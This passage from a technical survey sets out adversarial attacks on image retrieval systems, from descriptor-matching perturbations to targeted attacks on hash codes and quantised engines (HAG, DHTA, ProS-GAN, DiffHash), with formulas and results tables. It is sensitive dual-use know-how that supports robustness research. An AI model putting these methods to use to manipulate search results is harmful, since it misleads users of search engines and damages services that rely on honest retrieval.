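| mAP of target photo | 41.3 | 37.0 | 32.9 | 44.1 | 38.2 |
| Change with descriptor loss, GeM only | −0.0 | −0.5 | −4.4 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Change with descriptor loss, several poolings | −0.0 | −0.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Change with histogram loss | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Change with tensor loss | −0.1 | −0.0 | −0.7 | −0.0 | −0.0 |

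When the attacker knows the network and the resolution, searching with the altered flower image works almost exactly as well as searching with the hidden photo. If the attacker guesses the pooling method wrong, the retrieval score drops by up to 4.4 points, but averaging the descriptor loss over several pooling methods nearly eliminates this drop. Using the histogram loss works about as well, even for the two pooling methods its guarantee doesn't cover.

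The two result lists can differ even when their mAP is equal. However, the descriptors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.978 in every case except the GeM-only attack, where it fell as low as 0.909. The engines were also weak, because Tolias and colleagues used networks trained to label ImageNet pictures and did not fine-tune them for landmarks.

### Resizing and whitening

Resizing an altered image can stop it from matching its target. For example, a perturbation might consist of stripes one pixel wide, alternately 10 levels brighter and 10 levels darker. If the engine halves the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, the stripes vanish, but if it keeps every second pixel, the whole picture becomes 10 levels brighter or darker. Real perturbations also lie largely in such fine detail, so a flower that matches the tower at 1,024 pixels may not match it at 512.

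The attacker can guard against this by shrinking the picture inside the optimisation. If S is a set of likely resolutions and x^s is the picture shrunk to resolution s, the loss becomes

L(x) = average over s in S of ℓ(x^s, x_t^s) + λ‖x − x_c‖².

The distortion term still compares the full-size pictures. Optimising over several resolutions worked clearly better than optimising over one. Adding more small resolutions to the set helped against engines that shrink pictures a lot, but made the attack worse at larger sizes.

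Tolias and colleagues also blur the picture slightly before each shrinking step, by about 0.6 pixels when halving it. The blur removes one-pixel stripes, so they no longer lower the loss, and the optimiser has to use coarser patterns that survive many ways of shrinking. The attacker applies the blur only during this calculation, not to the picture sent to the engine.

The next table shows the results of this approach on RParis with GeM pooling and ResNet18, a more modern 18-layer network. All three attacks optimised over the same set of resolutions, which did not include 512.

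| | 1,024 pixels | 768 pixels | 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP of target photo | 46.9 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| Histogram loss, no blur | −1.9 | −7.2 | −20.7 |
| Histogram loss, blur | −1.8 | −6.0 | −11.9 |
| Descriptor loss, blur | −0.4 | −3.9 | −11.1 |

At 512 pixels, blurring nearly halved the loss, but the altered flower still scored about a quarter lower than the target photo. Blurring helped more on the Holidays dataset, where it cut the loss at that size from 17.1 points to 4.9.

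Whitening adds to the problem. The attacker ignores it during the optimisation because its parameters depend on pictures the engine's owner chose. With AlexNet at the original resolution, the target photos scored 47.5 with whitening and the altered flowers 47.3, so this hardly mattered. At 768 pixels, however, the altered flowers scored only 0.8 points below the target photos without whitening, but 5.1 points below with it. Whitening stretches the directions in which descriptors vary little, so it probably enlarges small mismatches left by resizing.

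### How far the carrier may change

In most of their experiments, Tolias and colleagues set λ to zero, which removes the penalty on distortion. The tower photo itself is then a perfect solution, but the optimiser starts at the flower and stops at the first good match it reaches, which still looks far more like the flower than the tower.

Raising λ keeps the picture closer to the carrier but makes the match worse. On RParis with AlexNet, the average similarity to the target was 0.990 at λ = 0, 0.987 at 0.1, 0.956 at 1 and 0.767 at 10. The reported distortions work out to a root-mean-square change of about 34, 23, 13 and 7 brightness levels per pixel value. Setting λ to 0.1 therefore reduces the distortion by about a third while barely weakening the match. In the pooling test, a similarity of 0.909 went with a loss of 4.4 points, so the loss at 0.767 would probably be considerably larger.

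These changes are often visible and far larger than the 2.5 levels that Zhou and colleagues used to move products within a ranking. Visible changes are acceptable for hiding a query, because the flower only has to look unlike the tower. Someone planting an innocent-looking picture in a gallery would need smaller changes and would have to accept a weaker match.

### A network the attacker has not seen

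All of these results assume that the attacker has the engine's convolutional layers. To test the attack without them, Tolias and colleagues optimised each flower against AlexNet and ResNet18 together, then used it on VGG16, which was also trained on ImageNet.

| Network searched | ROxford | RParis | Holidays | Copydays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used in the attack) | 26.9 → 24.6 | 41.3 → 35.8 | 81.5 → 78.4 | 80.4 → 75.5 |
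| ResNet18 (used in the attack) | 22.0 → 20.9 | 45.0 → 44.2 | 81.0 → 82.0 | 67.0 → 66.2 |
| VGG16 (unseen) | 38.1 → 3.2 | 54.0 → 6.6 | 85.7 → 13.1 | 80.0 → 7.1 |

Each cell gives the mAP of the target photos, followed by the mAP of the altered flowers that replace them. One altered flower can match a tower in two networks with little loss in either. But on VGG16, a third network, its mAP fell by 85% to 92%, so the search no longer found the tower. Tolias and colleagues concluded that these attacks are harder to transfer between networks in retrieval than in classification.

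The test was small, with two surrogate networks and one unseen network, and it used none of the techniques that researchers later developed to improve transfer. The attack failed on the unseen network, but a better attack might work.

### Why a match transfers badly

Untargeted attacks transfer much better, and one possible reason is geometric. A perturbation that moves the descriptor by the intended amount in the attacker's network may move it by that amount plus some error in another network. The error does little harm if the attacker only wants to leave the query's neighbourhood, because nearly every direction leads out, but it has to be small if the attacker wants to reach the tower's descriptor.

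Far fewer descriptors match a chosen target image than differ from the original, so a targeted attack has a much smaller region to aim for than an untargeted one. If descriptors with 512 numbers were spread evenly over a sphere, the cosine similarity of two random ones would average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A similarity of 0.5 would be about 11 standard deviations above the mean. Real descriptors are more bunched together, so the imbalance is smaller. Attackers can also choose a larger target, for example by aiming at the hash codes of a whole category instead of one image's code.

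When an attacker knows the network, moving an image away from its correct results is still very easy on current models. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked two models that identify where a photo was taken by retrieving similar street views. After a change of one brightness level, at most 0.2% of queries returned a correct first result.

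The closest comparison of the two goals across networks comes from face verification, where a model compares the descriptors of two photos to decide whether they show the same person. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022) used one surrogate to attack three other face models on 500 pairs of photos. With a standard transfer method that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, 62% to 97% of altered photos escaped a match with the same person. Even with changes of up to 16 levels, only 47% to 65% matched a different person. A new method raised the rate of matching a different person to between 63% and 84%.

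So a match can transfer, at least between networks trained on the same narrow task. Face verification is also an easier test than image search. A verification model accepts any pair whose similarity passes a threshold, while copying a result list requires a descriptor close enough to the target's to have the same neighbours.

Image retrieval has no such direct comparison, but one benchmark shows how little distortion can be enough to move an image's descriptor away from the original's. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2021), a competition in finding edited copies of pictures, included queries altered for this purpose. The organisers did not know which networks the contestants would use, so they computed the changes on networks they chose themselves. At a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels, queries made with VGG16 lowered the score of Multigrain, a retrieval model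 built on a different network, from 0.563 to 0.363, and queries made with DINO, a network trained without labels, lowered it to 0.332. The flower images that failed on VGG16 had changed far more than this.

Attacks that move a query away from its original results do not always transfer to other models either. The same VGG16 queries lowered the score of SSCD, a model trained specifically for copy detection, only from 0.812 to 0.804. Even queries made with SSCD itself lowered it only to 0.719, so faint changes seem to have little effect on this model, whichever model is used to make them.

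Matches also transfer badly because networks differ in which changes to an image they ignore. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same procedure as Tolias and colleagues for a different purpose. They started from random noise instead of a flower and altered it until a network's activations matched those for a real photo. When they matched the late layers of a standard 50-layer network, that network put the altered noise in the photo's category, but 28 other networks and people generally did not.

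Any network gives nearly the same output for a huge number of pictures, and most of these matches are specific to that network. Every good network gives similar descriptors to different photos of the tower, but the altered flower shares the tower's descriptor only because one network discards details that another may keep. Optimising against two networks rules out some of these accidental matches, but evidently leaves many that VGG16 does not share.

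Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, found the same pattern in newer networks using nearly blank images. They started with a blank white canvas, changed single colour values at random, and kept each change that raised the similarity to a chosen target. On DINOv3, a recent network trained only on images, the finished canvases differed from blank in about 0.6% of their values, and the intended category ranked first out of 1,000 in 85.8% of cases. But canvases made for DINOv3 transferred only weakly to OpenCLIP, a network that compares images with text, and vice versa. Each DINOv3 target was the average descriptor of 50 photos, and the canvases reached a mean similarity of only 0.54 to it, so even a loose match in one network was mostly lost in the other.

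A closer match on the surrogate may not help an attack transfer to another model. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) altered pictures to match a text label in CLIP, a model that can compare images with text, then measured whether a separate classifier found more evidence of the label. Among pictures made with ordinary CLIP, those that matched the label more closely did not give the classifier more evidence of it. Longer optimisation raised the match in the attacked network but did not improve transfer.

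The choice of surrogate made a larger difference. Yang and Zhou also attacked versions of CLIP that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed images. At a very large budget of 64 levels, pictures made with the best of these models raised the classifier's evidence score by 5.2, compared with about 0.8 for ordinary CLIP. Blending a picture half and half with a real photo of the target raised it by 5.4. Feather and colleagues found that other networks recognised matched noise more often when it came from an adversarially trained network, and they suggest that this training removes some of each network's peculiarities. An attacker trying to match a target on an unknown engine may therefore do better with an adversarially trained surrogate, though neither group tested this on a search engine's result lists.

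## Attacking binary hash codes

An engine that stores hash codes keeps only the sign of each network output. If an attacker lowers one output from 2.0 to 0.1, its bit is still +1 and the search results stay the same. If the output drops to −0.1, the bit flips, and the query's Hamming distance to every gallery image rises or falls by one. Because the sign function is flat on either side of zero, the gradient is zero at every pixel, which blocks PGD just as it hinders training.

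Attackers who have the network's weights replace the sign function with a smooth curve that resembles it, so that they can compute useful gradients. They must then choose which code to aim for, and most of the progress since the first attack has come from choosing better codes.

### A smooth replacement for the sign function

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search*, introduced the first attack on deep hashing, which they called hash adversary generation (HAG). It is untargeted. Let f(x′) be the K network outputs for the altered query x′, and let h be the hash code of the original. HAG replaces sign(f(x′)) with tanh(αf(x′)), where α is a number between 0 and 1, and minimises

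loss = (1/K) h·tanh(αf(x′)).

A lower inner product means a larger Hamming distance, so this pushes the new code away from the old one.

Hashing networks use tanh with α = 1 during training. This works poorly for attacking a trained network, because training pushes the outputs away from zero and into the nearly flat parts of the curve. At an output of 5, tanh has a slope of about 0.0002. With α = 0.1, the slope there is about 0.08, more than 400 times as large.

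However, a small α turns the curve into nearly a straight line. The loss then rewards pushing an output further in the right direction almost as much as moving one across zero, although only the second changes a bit. Suppose the attacker wants two bits to be +1 and has two altered pictures to choose from:

| Outputs | Bits | Sum of tanh values, α = 0.1 | Sum of tanh values, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
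| −1 and 5 | −1, +1 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | +1, +1 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The first picture scores higher with α = 0.1, even though one of its bits is wrong, but the second scores higher with α = 1. HAG therefore begins with a small α, so that the outputs start to change, and raises it in steps. Bai and colleagues adopted this schedule for their attack, keeping α at 0.1 for the first 1,000 steps and then using 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for 200 steps each. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) uses the same curve for both untargeted and targeted attacks.

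Once a bit has flipped, HAG also removes it from the loss, so that the rest of the perturbation budget goes to bits that have not flipped.

### Moving away from one picture or from a category

HAG is designed to flip every bit of the query's own code, but the resulting code may not be the farthest from those of the correct results. Suppose the query's code is (+, +, +, −), while most pictures of the same category have (+, +, +, +). Flipping every bit of the query's code gives (−, −, −, +), which still matches most of the category in the last bit. The code (−, −, −, −) would differ from theirs in all four bits.

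*A Smart Adversarial Attack on Deep Hashing Based Image Retrieval* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack usually called SDHA. It moves the query away from a group of relevant images, with weights designed to lower average precision. It also uses a different smooth distance, computed bit by bit, to waste less of the perturbation. Lu and colleagues reported that SDHA matched the effect of earlier attacks with smaller changes to the image, and that it also worked for targeted attacks.

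*Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared the two attacks on three photo collections: Flickr-25K (25,000 photos, 38 labels), MS-COCO (about 120,000 photos, 80 labels) and NUS-WIDE. Photos often carry several labels, and a result counts as relevant if it shares at least one with the query. The table gives mAP in percent for 32-bit codes, first with each attack's published settings and then with 20 PGD steps for both.

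| | Flickr-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries | 81.4 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| HAG, published settings | 24.4 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| SDHA, published settings | 19.6 | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| HAG, 20 steps | 25.0 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| SDHA, 20 steps | 24.7 | 18.3 | 15.4 |

With the published settings, SDHA clearly outperformed HAG on Flickr-25K. When both ran for 20 steps, this advantage almost disappeared. HAG did better on NUS-WIDE in both tests. SDHA may need more steps because its loss is more complicated. The tests also provide little evidence about Lu and colleagues' main claim, which concerns how small a perturbation can achieve a given effect.

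HAG normally takes 2,000 steps, but cutting them to 20 weakened the attack by less than two points on every collection. An attacker who only wants to ruin the results therefore needs very little computation. Wang, Bai and colleagues' "pharos-guided" attack, which moves the query away from relevant pictures and towards irrelevant ones, did more damage than either version of HAG.

### Attacking codebook entries

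Some engines compress descriptors by product quantisation instead of hashing. They cut each descriptor into pieces and replace each piece with the most similar entry, or centroid, from a small codebook. For example, an engine might cut a descriptor of 512 numbers into four pieces of 128 and keep a codebook of 16 centroids for each piece. It then stores each gallery image as four centroid indices of four bits each, or 16 bits in total. Distances between centroids can take many more values than the 17 possible between 16-bit hash codes.

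Choosing the most similar centroid also blocks the gradient, because the choice stays the same until another centroid becomes the better match. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Product Quantization Network for Image Retrieval*, replaced this choice with probabilities. For a piece z of the descriptor and centroids c₁, c₂ and so on, the probability of centroid k is

p_k = exp(z·c_k) / Σ exp(z·c_j),

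where the sum runs over all centroids in that codebook. These probabilities change smoothly with the pixels.

They tried two ways of using them. The first lowers the probability of the centroid the engine originally chose, much as a classifier attack lowers the probability of the correct class. But the piece may just move to a very similar centroid. For example, if the original probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and the first two centroids are nearly identical, moving from the first to the second changes the stored number but hardly affects the distances.

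The second version avoids this by minimising

loss = Σ p_k log p′_k,

where p_k is the original probability and p′_k the new one, summed over every centroid and every piece. In the example, the first two centroids carry 85% of the weight, so the attack pushes the piece away from both of them.

With a budget of 8 levels and only five steps, the second version cut mAP on Cifar-10 from 81.0 to 12.3 for 16-bit codes computed with AlexNet. Cifar-10 has ten categories of equal size, so a random ordering would score about 10. The first version reached 13.7. An attack that ignored the codebooks and pushed the descriptor away from its original position reached 27.5. On NUS-WIDE, the second version lowered mAP from 65.7 to 28.9, the first version lowered it to 31.5, and the attack that ignored the codebooks lowered it to 47.7.

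Most of the improvement thus came from attacking the codebook probabilities, and considering every centroid added a little more. The short run may also have hurt the simple descriptor attack, because that attack's gradient is close to zero near the original picture.

Engines can also quantise only the gallery images and compare them with the query's unquantised descriptor. This gave no protection, and mAP on Cifar-10 fell to 10.2. Training the network and codebooks together improved clean retrieval but made the engine easier to attack. At 36 bits, the jointly trained model scored 89.7 on clean queries and 6.5 on altered ones, compared with 84.1 and 17.2 for the model trained in two stages.

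Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) later added a targeted version in *Adversarial Examples Generation for Deep Product Quantization Networks on Image Retrieval*, using a method they call sample space averaging.

### Choosing a target code by majority vote

A targeted attacker could pick one picture of the desired category and alter the query until its hash code matches the picture's. This applies the flower-and-tower attack of Tolias and colleagues to binary codes. But the chosen picture may be unusual for its category. If it shows a cat whose hash code is close to those of dogs, the altered query will return dogs as well as cats.

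Bai and colleagues therefore aim for a whole set of pictures in their deep hashing targeted attack (DHTA). They take n reference pictures with the target label, compute their hash codes h₁ to h_n, and look for the code h with the smallest average distance to them:

average distance = (1/n) Σ d(h, h_i),

where d is the Hamming distance. They call the best code the anchor code and find it with a majority vote on each bit. If more reference codes have +1 than −1 in the first position, the anchor code has +1 there, and so on for the other positions. Ties go to +1.

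Take three reference pictures with four-bit codes:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Total distance to the three codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | + | + | − | − | 4 |
| Picture B | + | − | − | + | 4 |
| Picture C | − | + | − | + | 4 |
| Anchor code | + | + | − | + | 3 |

The anchor code differs from each of the three pictures' codes in one bit, so its total distance to them is 3. Any two of the pictures' codes differ in two bits, so a query with the same code as one of the pictures would have a total distance of 4.

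No code can do better. Hamming distance counts disagreements, so the total distance from h to the reference codes can be added up one position at a time. At each position, h disagrees with every reference code that has the other sign, so choosing the majority sign minimizes the disagreements there without affecting any other position. The smallest possible total is therefore the number of reference codes with the minority sign at each position, summed over all K positions, which is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3 in the example.

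The theorem guarantees only the smallest average distance, which does not always give good search results. Suppose two reference pictures have the code (+, +, +, +) and two have (−, −, −, −). Every position is tied, so all 16 possible codes have the same total distance of 8. The code (+, +, −, −) is two bits away from every picture, while (+, +, +, +) matches half of them exactly. So a category whose pictures form separate groups may have no single code that represents it well.

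Nor does the theorem show that a picture with the anchor code exists within the perturbation budget. With h_a as the anchor code, the attack tries to find one by minimising

loss = −(1/K) h_a·tanh(αf(x′))

with PGD.

### How well the vote works

Bai and colleagues trained a hashing network on 100 ImageNet categories and altered 100 queries, each with a randomly chosen target category. They drew nine reference pictures for each target from the gallery. The table gives the results as percentages, based on the first 1,000 pictures returned.

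| Code length | 16 bits | 32 bits | 48 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-MAP, untouched query | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| t-MAP, one reference picture | 44.4 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| t-MAP, nine reference pictures (DHTA) | 63.7 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| mAP, untouched query | 51.0 | 62.7 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

At 32 bits, t-MAP was 1.36 without an attack, 58.32 with one reference and 77.76 with nine. Random noise of the same maximum size had no effect, so the network is sensitive to the direction of the change and not just to its size. The vote helped less on NUS-WIDE, where it raised t-MAP at 32 bits from 78.6 with one reference to 85.7 with nine, but unmodified queries already scored 36.0 there.

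The attacker needs only a few reference images. In tests with 1 to 13 images, t-MAP rose with the number used, and three were enough for it to exceed the mAP of unmodified queries at every code length. Each extra image adds a vote on each bit, so a single unusual image is less likely to decide it.

The attack depended more heavily on the perturbation budget. At 32 bits, t-MAP rose from 25.4 with a budget of about 2.5 brightness levels to 61.3 with 5 levels, 75.1 with 8, 79.0 with 10 and 79.2 with 13. A change of 2.5 levels was enough for Zhou and colleagues to move a product through most of a ranking, but it rarely changes enough bits to reach another category. Raising the budget beyond 10 levels adds almost nothing, probably because most queries are already close enough to the anchor code.

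More steps also raised t-MAP, but unevenly. At 32 bits, it was 66.3 with 100 steps, 68.3 with 500, 68.4 with 1,000, 74.1 with 1,500 and 77.8 with 2,000. The plateau falls in the phase when α stays at 0.1, and t-MAP improves again when α starts to rise. This fits the weakness of a small α, which rewards progress on bits that are already correct.

Bai and colleagues also tried to match the features just before the hashing layer with those of a target picture. At 32 bits, this gave a t-MAP of only 28.5, and they concluded that it is better to attack the hash code than the features behind it. Comparing this result with DHTA's is slightly unfair, because DHTA used nine reference images and the feature attack used one, but attacking the hash code of a single picture still gave 58.3. Matching all the features probably wastes effort on differences that the hashing layer ignores.

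The method also worked on video search. On UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips of human actions, it raised t-MAP with 32-bit codes from 1.7 to 66.2, while an attack using one reference clip reached 53.5.

### Categories the network never learned

An attacker may want results from a category that was not in the network's training data. Bai and colleagues tested this with ten other ImageNet categories. They computed the anchor codes with the network trained on the original 100 categories, without retraining it.

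For 32-bit codes, t-MAP was 46.3 with five reference pictures, 50.9 with seven and 54.1 with nine or eleven. An anchor code can therefore represent a category the network was not trained on, because pictures of the same kind still tend to get similar codes. Even the highest score is well below the 77.8 for known categories, which could mean the altered queries missed their anchor codes or the codes of unseen categories are more scattered. Search scores for ordinary pictures from the ten new categories would help distinguish these explanations, but Bai and colleagues do not give them.

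### Why a fake query can beat a real one

In the ImageNet test, DHTA's t-MAP was higher than the mAP of unaltered queries at every code length. For example, a picture of a dog altered to retrieve cats would do so more accurately than a typical real picture of a cat. Both queries use the same network and gallery, but an ordinary query gets whatever code the network happens to give it, while the attacker aims for the best code available.

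In the four-bit example, the gallery contains three pictures of cats, A, B and C, and a picture of a dog with the code (+, +, +, −). A new photo of a cat gets the same code as A.

| Query | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Distance to the dog | Average precision, "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cat photo with A's code | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Altered picture with the anchor code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |

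A search with the real photo ranks the dog second, ahead of cats B and C. A search with the altered picture ranks all three cats ahead of the dog, although none of the cats has exactly the same code as the altered picture. mAP is averaged over many queries, including real pictures with unusual poses, poor lighting or several objects, and these pictures often get codes at the edge of their category.

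The results with one reference picture support this explanation. An attacker who copies a single picture's code can at best get that picture's search results, including its mistakes. The t-MAP of this attack stayed 4 to 7 points below the mAP of untouched queries at all four code lengths. The extra accuracy appears only when the attacker combines several codes.

A t-MAP above the clean mAP therefore shows that the gallery's codes separate the categories better than the results of ordinary queries suggest, not that the attack has overcome some limit of the engine. Poorly separated codes would limit the attacker too.

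### Targeted attacks as a way to ruin results

A targeted attack can also serve as an untargeted one, because a dog image altered to retrieve cats no longer retrieves dogs. On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues found that DHTA, a targeted attack, lowered the mAP for the original label more than HAG, an untargeted attack, at three of four code lengths. At 64 bits, the mAP fell from 70.1 to 1.7 with DHTA and to 2.3 with HAG.

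The order reverses on collections where pictures carry several labels. Wang, Bai and colleagues measured a mAP of 32.6 after DHTA and 24.4 after HAG on Flickr-25K, and 26.0 after DHTA and 14.3 after HAG on NUS-WIDE. This is probably because labels occur together. If the original query shows a street and the target label is "car", many of the car pictures retrieved after the attack will also show streets and will still count as correct.

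### A generator that produces the altered picture in one pass

DHTA needs a separate optimisation for every query. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing*, trained a network, ProS-GAN, to do the work in advance. It takes a picture and a target label and produces the altered picture in a single pass. It consists of three networks:

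- A label network turns the target label into a set of features and a target code, which they call the prototype code.
- A generator combines those features with the original picture and outputs the altered one.
- A discriminator tries to tell altered pictures from real ones and to name their categories, which pushes the generator towards realistic pictures that carry traces of the target category.

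The prototype code differs from the anchor code because it also depends on pictures outside the target category. Suppose six of nine target pictures and nine of ten other pictures have +1 in the first position of their codes. A majority vote among the target pictures chooses +1, but −1 would separate the two groups better, because +1 brings the query closer to a larger share of the other pictures than of the target pictures.

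To learn such codes, Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare the prototype code h with the code b of each training picture. They define

Ω = ½ h·b = K/2 − d(h, b)

and treat 1/(1 + exp(−Ω)) as the probability that the picture belongs to the target category. This is above one half when fewer than half the bits differ. Training raises it for pictures with the target label and lowers it for the rest.

The generator's loss combines the distance between the altered picture's code and the prototype code, the squared change to the picture, and a term from the discriminator. A weight on the squared change sets the balance between a faint change and a strong attack. Training requires gradients from the attacked hashing network, so this is a white-box method, but the trained generator no longer needs access to that network.

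ProS-GAN is clearly fast, but its advantage in accuracy over DHTA depends on how the two are compared. Wang, Zhang and colleagues let DHTA change each pixel by at most 8 levels. They set no such cap for ProS-GAN's generator, and only penalized the squared change. The next table compares ProS-GAN with two versions of DHTA on 32-bit codes. Both versions have the same cap, but the 100-step version moves every pixel by a full level at each step, so it uses more of the allowed change. "Average change" is the root-mean-square change as a percentage of the brightness range.

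| | Untouched query | DHTA, 2,000 steps | DHTA, 100 steps | ProS-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-MAP, Flickr-25K | 63.5 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 91.1 |
| t-MAP, NUS-WIDE | 55.7 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| t-MAP, MS-COCO | 42.7 | 63.2 | 64.5 | 71.7 |
| Average change | 0 | 0.6–0.8 | 2.5–2.6 | 1.9–2.2 |
| Seconds per picture | 0 | 5.6–10 | 0.27–0.28 | 0.005–0.006 |

ProS-GAN changes images 2.3 to 3 times as much as the standard version of DHTA does, so their t-MAPs are not directly comparable. The 100-step version of DHTA is a fairer comparison because its average change is slightly larger than ProS-GAN's. ProS-GAN's t-MAP is higher than that version's by 2.5 points on Flickr-25K, 1 point on NUS-WIDE and 7 points on MS-COCO.

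Most of this lead seems to come from the prototype code rather than the generator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also searched with the two kinds of target code directly, without generating an image. The anchor codes scored 88.7, 78.4 and 64.4 on the three collections, almost the same as DHTA's 100-step attack, so DHTA was already close to the limit set by its target code. The prototype codes scored 92.9, 81.3 and 71.9. Ordinary optimisation towards a prototype code would probably match ProS-GAN's accuracy, though more slowly.

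The time per picture also excludes the time spent training the generator. Wang, Bai and colleagues later spread the training time over their 2,100 test queries and got about 5 seconds per picture on NUS-WIDE, or nearly three hours in total. On their hardware, 2,000 steps of DHTA took 0.6 seconds per picture. An attacker would therefore have to alter about 18,000 pictures before the generator saved any time, and would need to train a new generator for each new hashing network. ProS-GAN is useful mainly when the attacker has to alter pictures instantly, for example while intercepting a stream of searches.

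The generator was also less consistent in that later comparison. Against a hashing network based on AlexNet, ProS-GAN lowered the original label's mAP on Flickr-25K only from 81.4 to 76.3, while DHTA lowered it to 32.6. Against six hashing models based on VGG-11, ProS-GAN was far more effective and cut mAP on NUS-WIDE to about 30 for five of them and to 63 for the sixth. A generator can evidently fail to learn a good attack for some networks, whereas DHTA optimises each picture directly and worked on all the networks tested.

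### Guiding the attack with text

ProS-GAN needs labelled training pictures and a target category from a fixed list. *DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the label with a written description of a target picture. Its attack works inside the image generator Stable Diffusion and changes a picture's latent representation, a smaller grid of numbers that represents the picture, instead of changing the pixels directly.

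The attacker starts with a query picture, a target picture and text describing each of them. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. A language model that can read images writes descriptions of the target picture. Another model, CLIP, scores how well each description fits, and the attacker discards the poor ones.
2. A small network called HashAlignNet turns the description into a target hash code. Liu, Zhou and colleagues train it beforehand on 5,000 pictures, so that the code it computes from a description matches the code the hashing model gives the picture.
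3. The attacker converts the query picture into its latent representation by running the image generator's steps in reverse.
4. An optimiser changes that representation over 30 steps. The loss pulls its code towards the target code and penalises large or uneven changes. A further term keeps the image generator's attention on the parts of the picture that the original description mentions.
5. The image generator converts the result back into an ordinary picture.

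In the algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, HashAlignNet computes the altered picture's code during the optimisation. Its continuous outputs supply the gradient, so it serves much the same purpose as tanh in the earlier attacks. Removing HashAlignNet lowered t-MAP from 82.1 to 22.2 in one test. The paper presents the latent representation as a way around the zero gradient of the sign function, but changing the representation does not by itself make a bit change smoothly.

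Unlike ProS-GAN, DiffHash still optimises every picture separately. It took 19.5 seconds per picture on NUS-WIDE, compared with 0.06 seconds for ProS-GAN on the same task. Liu, Zhou and colleagues put ProS-GAN's training time at about ten hours, so DiffHash would be quicker overall for up to about 1,800 pictures. This estimate excludes the time needed to train HashAlignNet, which they do not report.

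They tested the attacks on a hashing model with a 50-layer network and scored the first 5,000 results. The next table gives t-MAP for 32-bit codes.

| | NUS-WIDE | Flickr-25K | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched query | 26.7 | 42.8 | 21.7 |
| DHTA | 36.1 | 52.4 | 29.5 |
| ProS-GAN | 74.3 | 61.0 | 55.7 |
| DiffHash | 80.0 | 62.7 | 59.4 |

DiffHash had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations of collection and code length. Its lead over the next best attack was often small, for example 0.9 points on Flickr-25K with 64-bit codes.

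DHTA's results are surprisingly low. It gained only 9 points over untouched queries on NUS-WIDE, compared with 50 in Bai and colleagues' own test. The hashing models differ, but Wang, Bai and colleagues used DHTA on the same type of hashing model, built on an 11-layer network, and cut its mAP on NUS-WIDE from 80 to 27. On another hashing model, DPSH, Liu, Zhou and colleagues measured a t-MAP of 65.3 for untouched queries and 57.4 after DHTA, so the targeted attack apparently made the target category rarer in the search results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had used DHTA to raise t-MAP from 56 to 76 on a DPSH model and the same collection. The different networks and choices of target may explain some of this, but DHTA probably did not run at full strength in the tests where it scored low.

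On NUS-WIDE, DiffHash raised t-MAP by only 2 points on both DPSH and HashNet, a similar model. On MS-COCO, it raised t-MAP by 23 points on DPSH and 29 on HashNet.

It is also unclear whether the attacks had equal budgets. Liu, Zhou and colleagues state a limit of 8 levels per pixel for the comparison, but their published algorithm has no step that enforces it on DiffHash. The algorithm only penalises changes to the latent representation, and a small change there can alter many pixels when the generator rebuilds the image. Even rebuilding an unaltered image usually changes fine details. Liu, Zhou and colleagues show examples in which DiffHash's images look cleaner than those of other attacks, but they do not measure the size of the changes. An attack that exceeds 8 levels may still be hard to notice, but its t-MAP can't be compared directly with that of an attack that stays within the limit.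 The comparison therefore does not show that text guidance makes better use of a given budget, although they also report a large advantage on networks not used to create the attack.

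## Attacking a search engine without access to its model

The attacks on hash codes described so far used gradients from the hashing network. Companies keep the weights of their search engines secret, so an outsider must use transfer attacks or query the engine. Both methods can ruin a search fairly reliably, but making an unknown engine return results the attacker has chosen is much harder, especially when the engine uses hash codes.

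### Why targeted attacks on hash codes rarely transfer

In *You See What I Want You to See*, Xiao and Wang (2021) used four standard attack methods to alter pictures on a 152-layer network, then tested them on a 50-layer network. The second network gave about 10% of the pictures the target label when both networks were ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but fewer than 1% succeeded when both were hashing networks.

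The 10% figure is on the high side. In a larger test with eight classifiers, Xiao and Wang measured average transfer rates of 0.9% for plain PGD and 4.2% for the best of the older methods. On six hashing networks, the same two methods averaged 0.5% and 0.9%. The gap between classifiers and hashing networks is therefore closer to twofold to fivefold than to tenfold. It may be smaller still, because the hashing averages leave out pairs of pictures whose codes were already similar.

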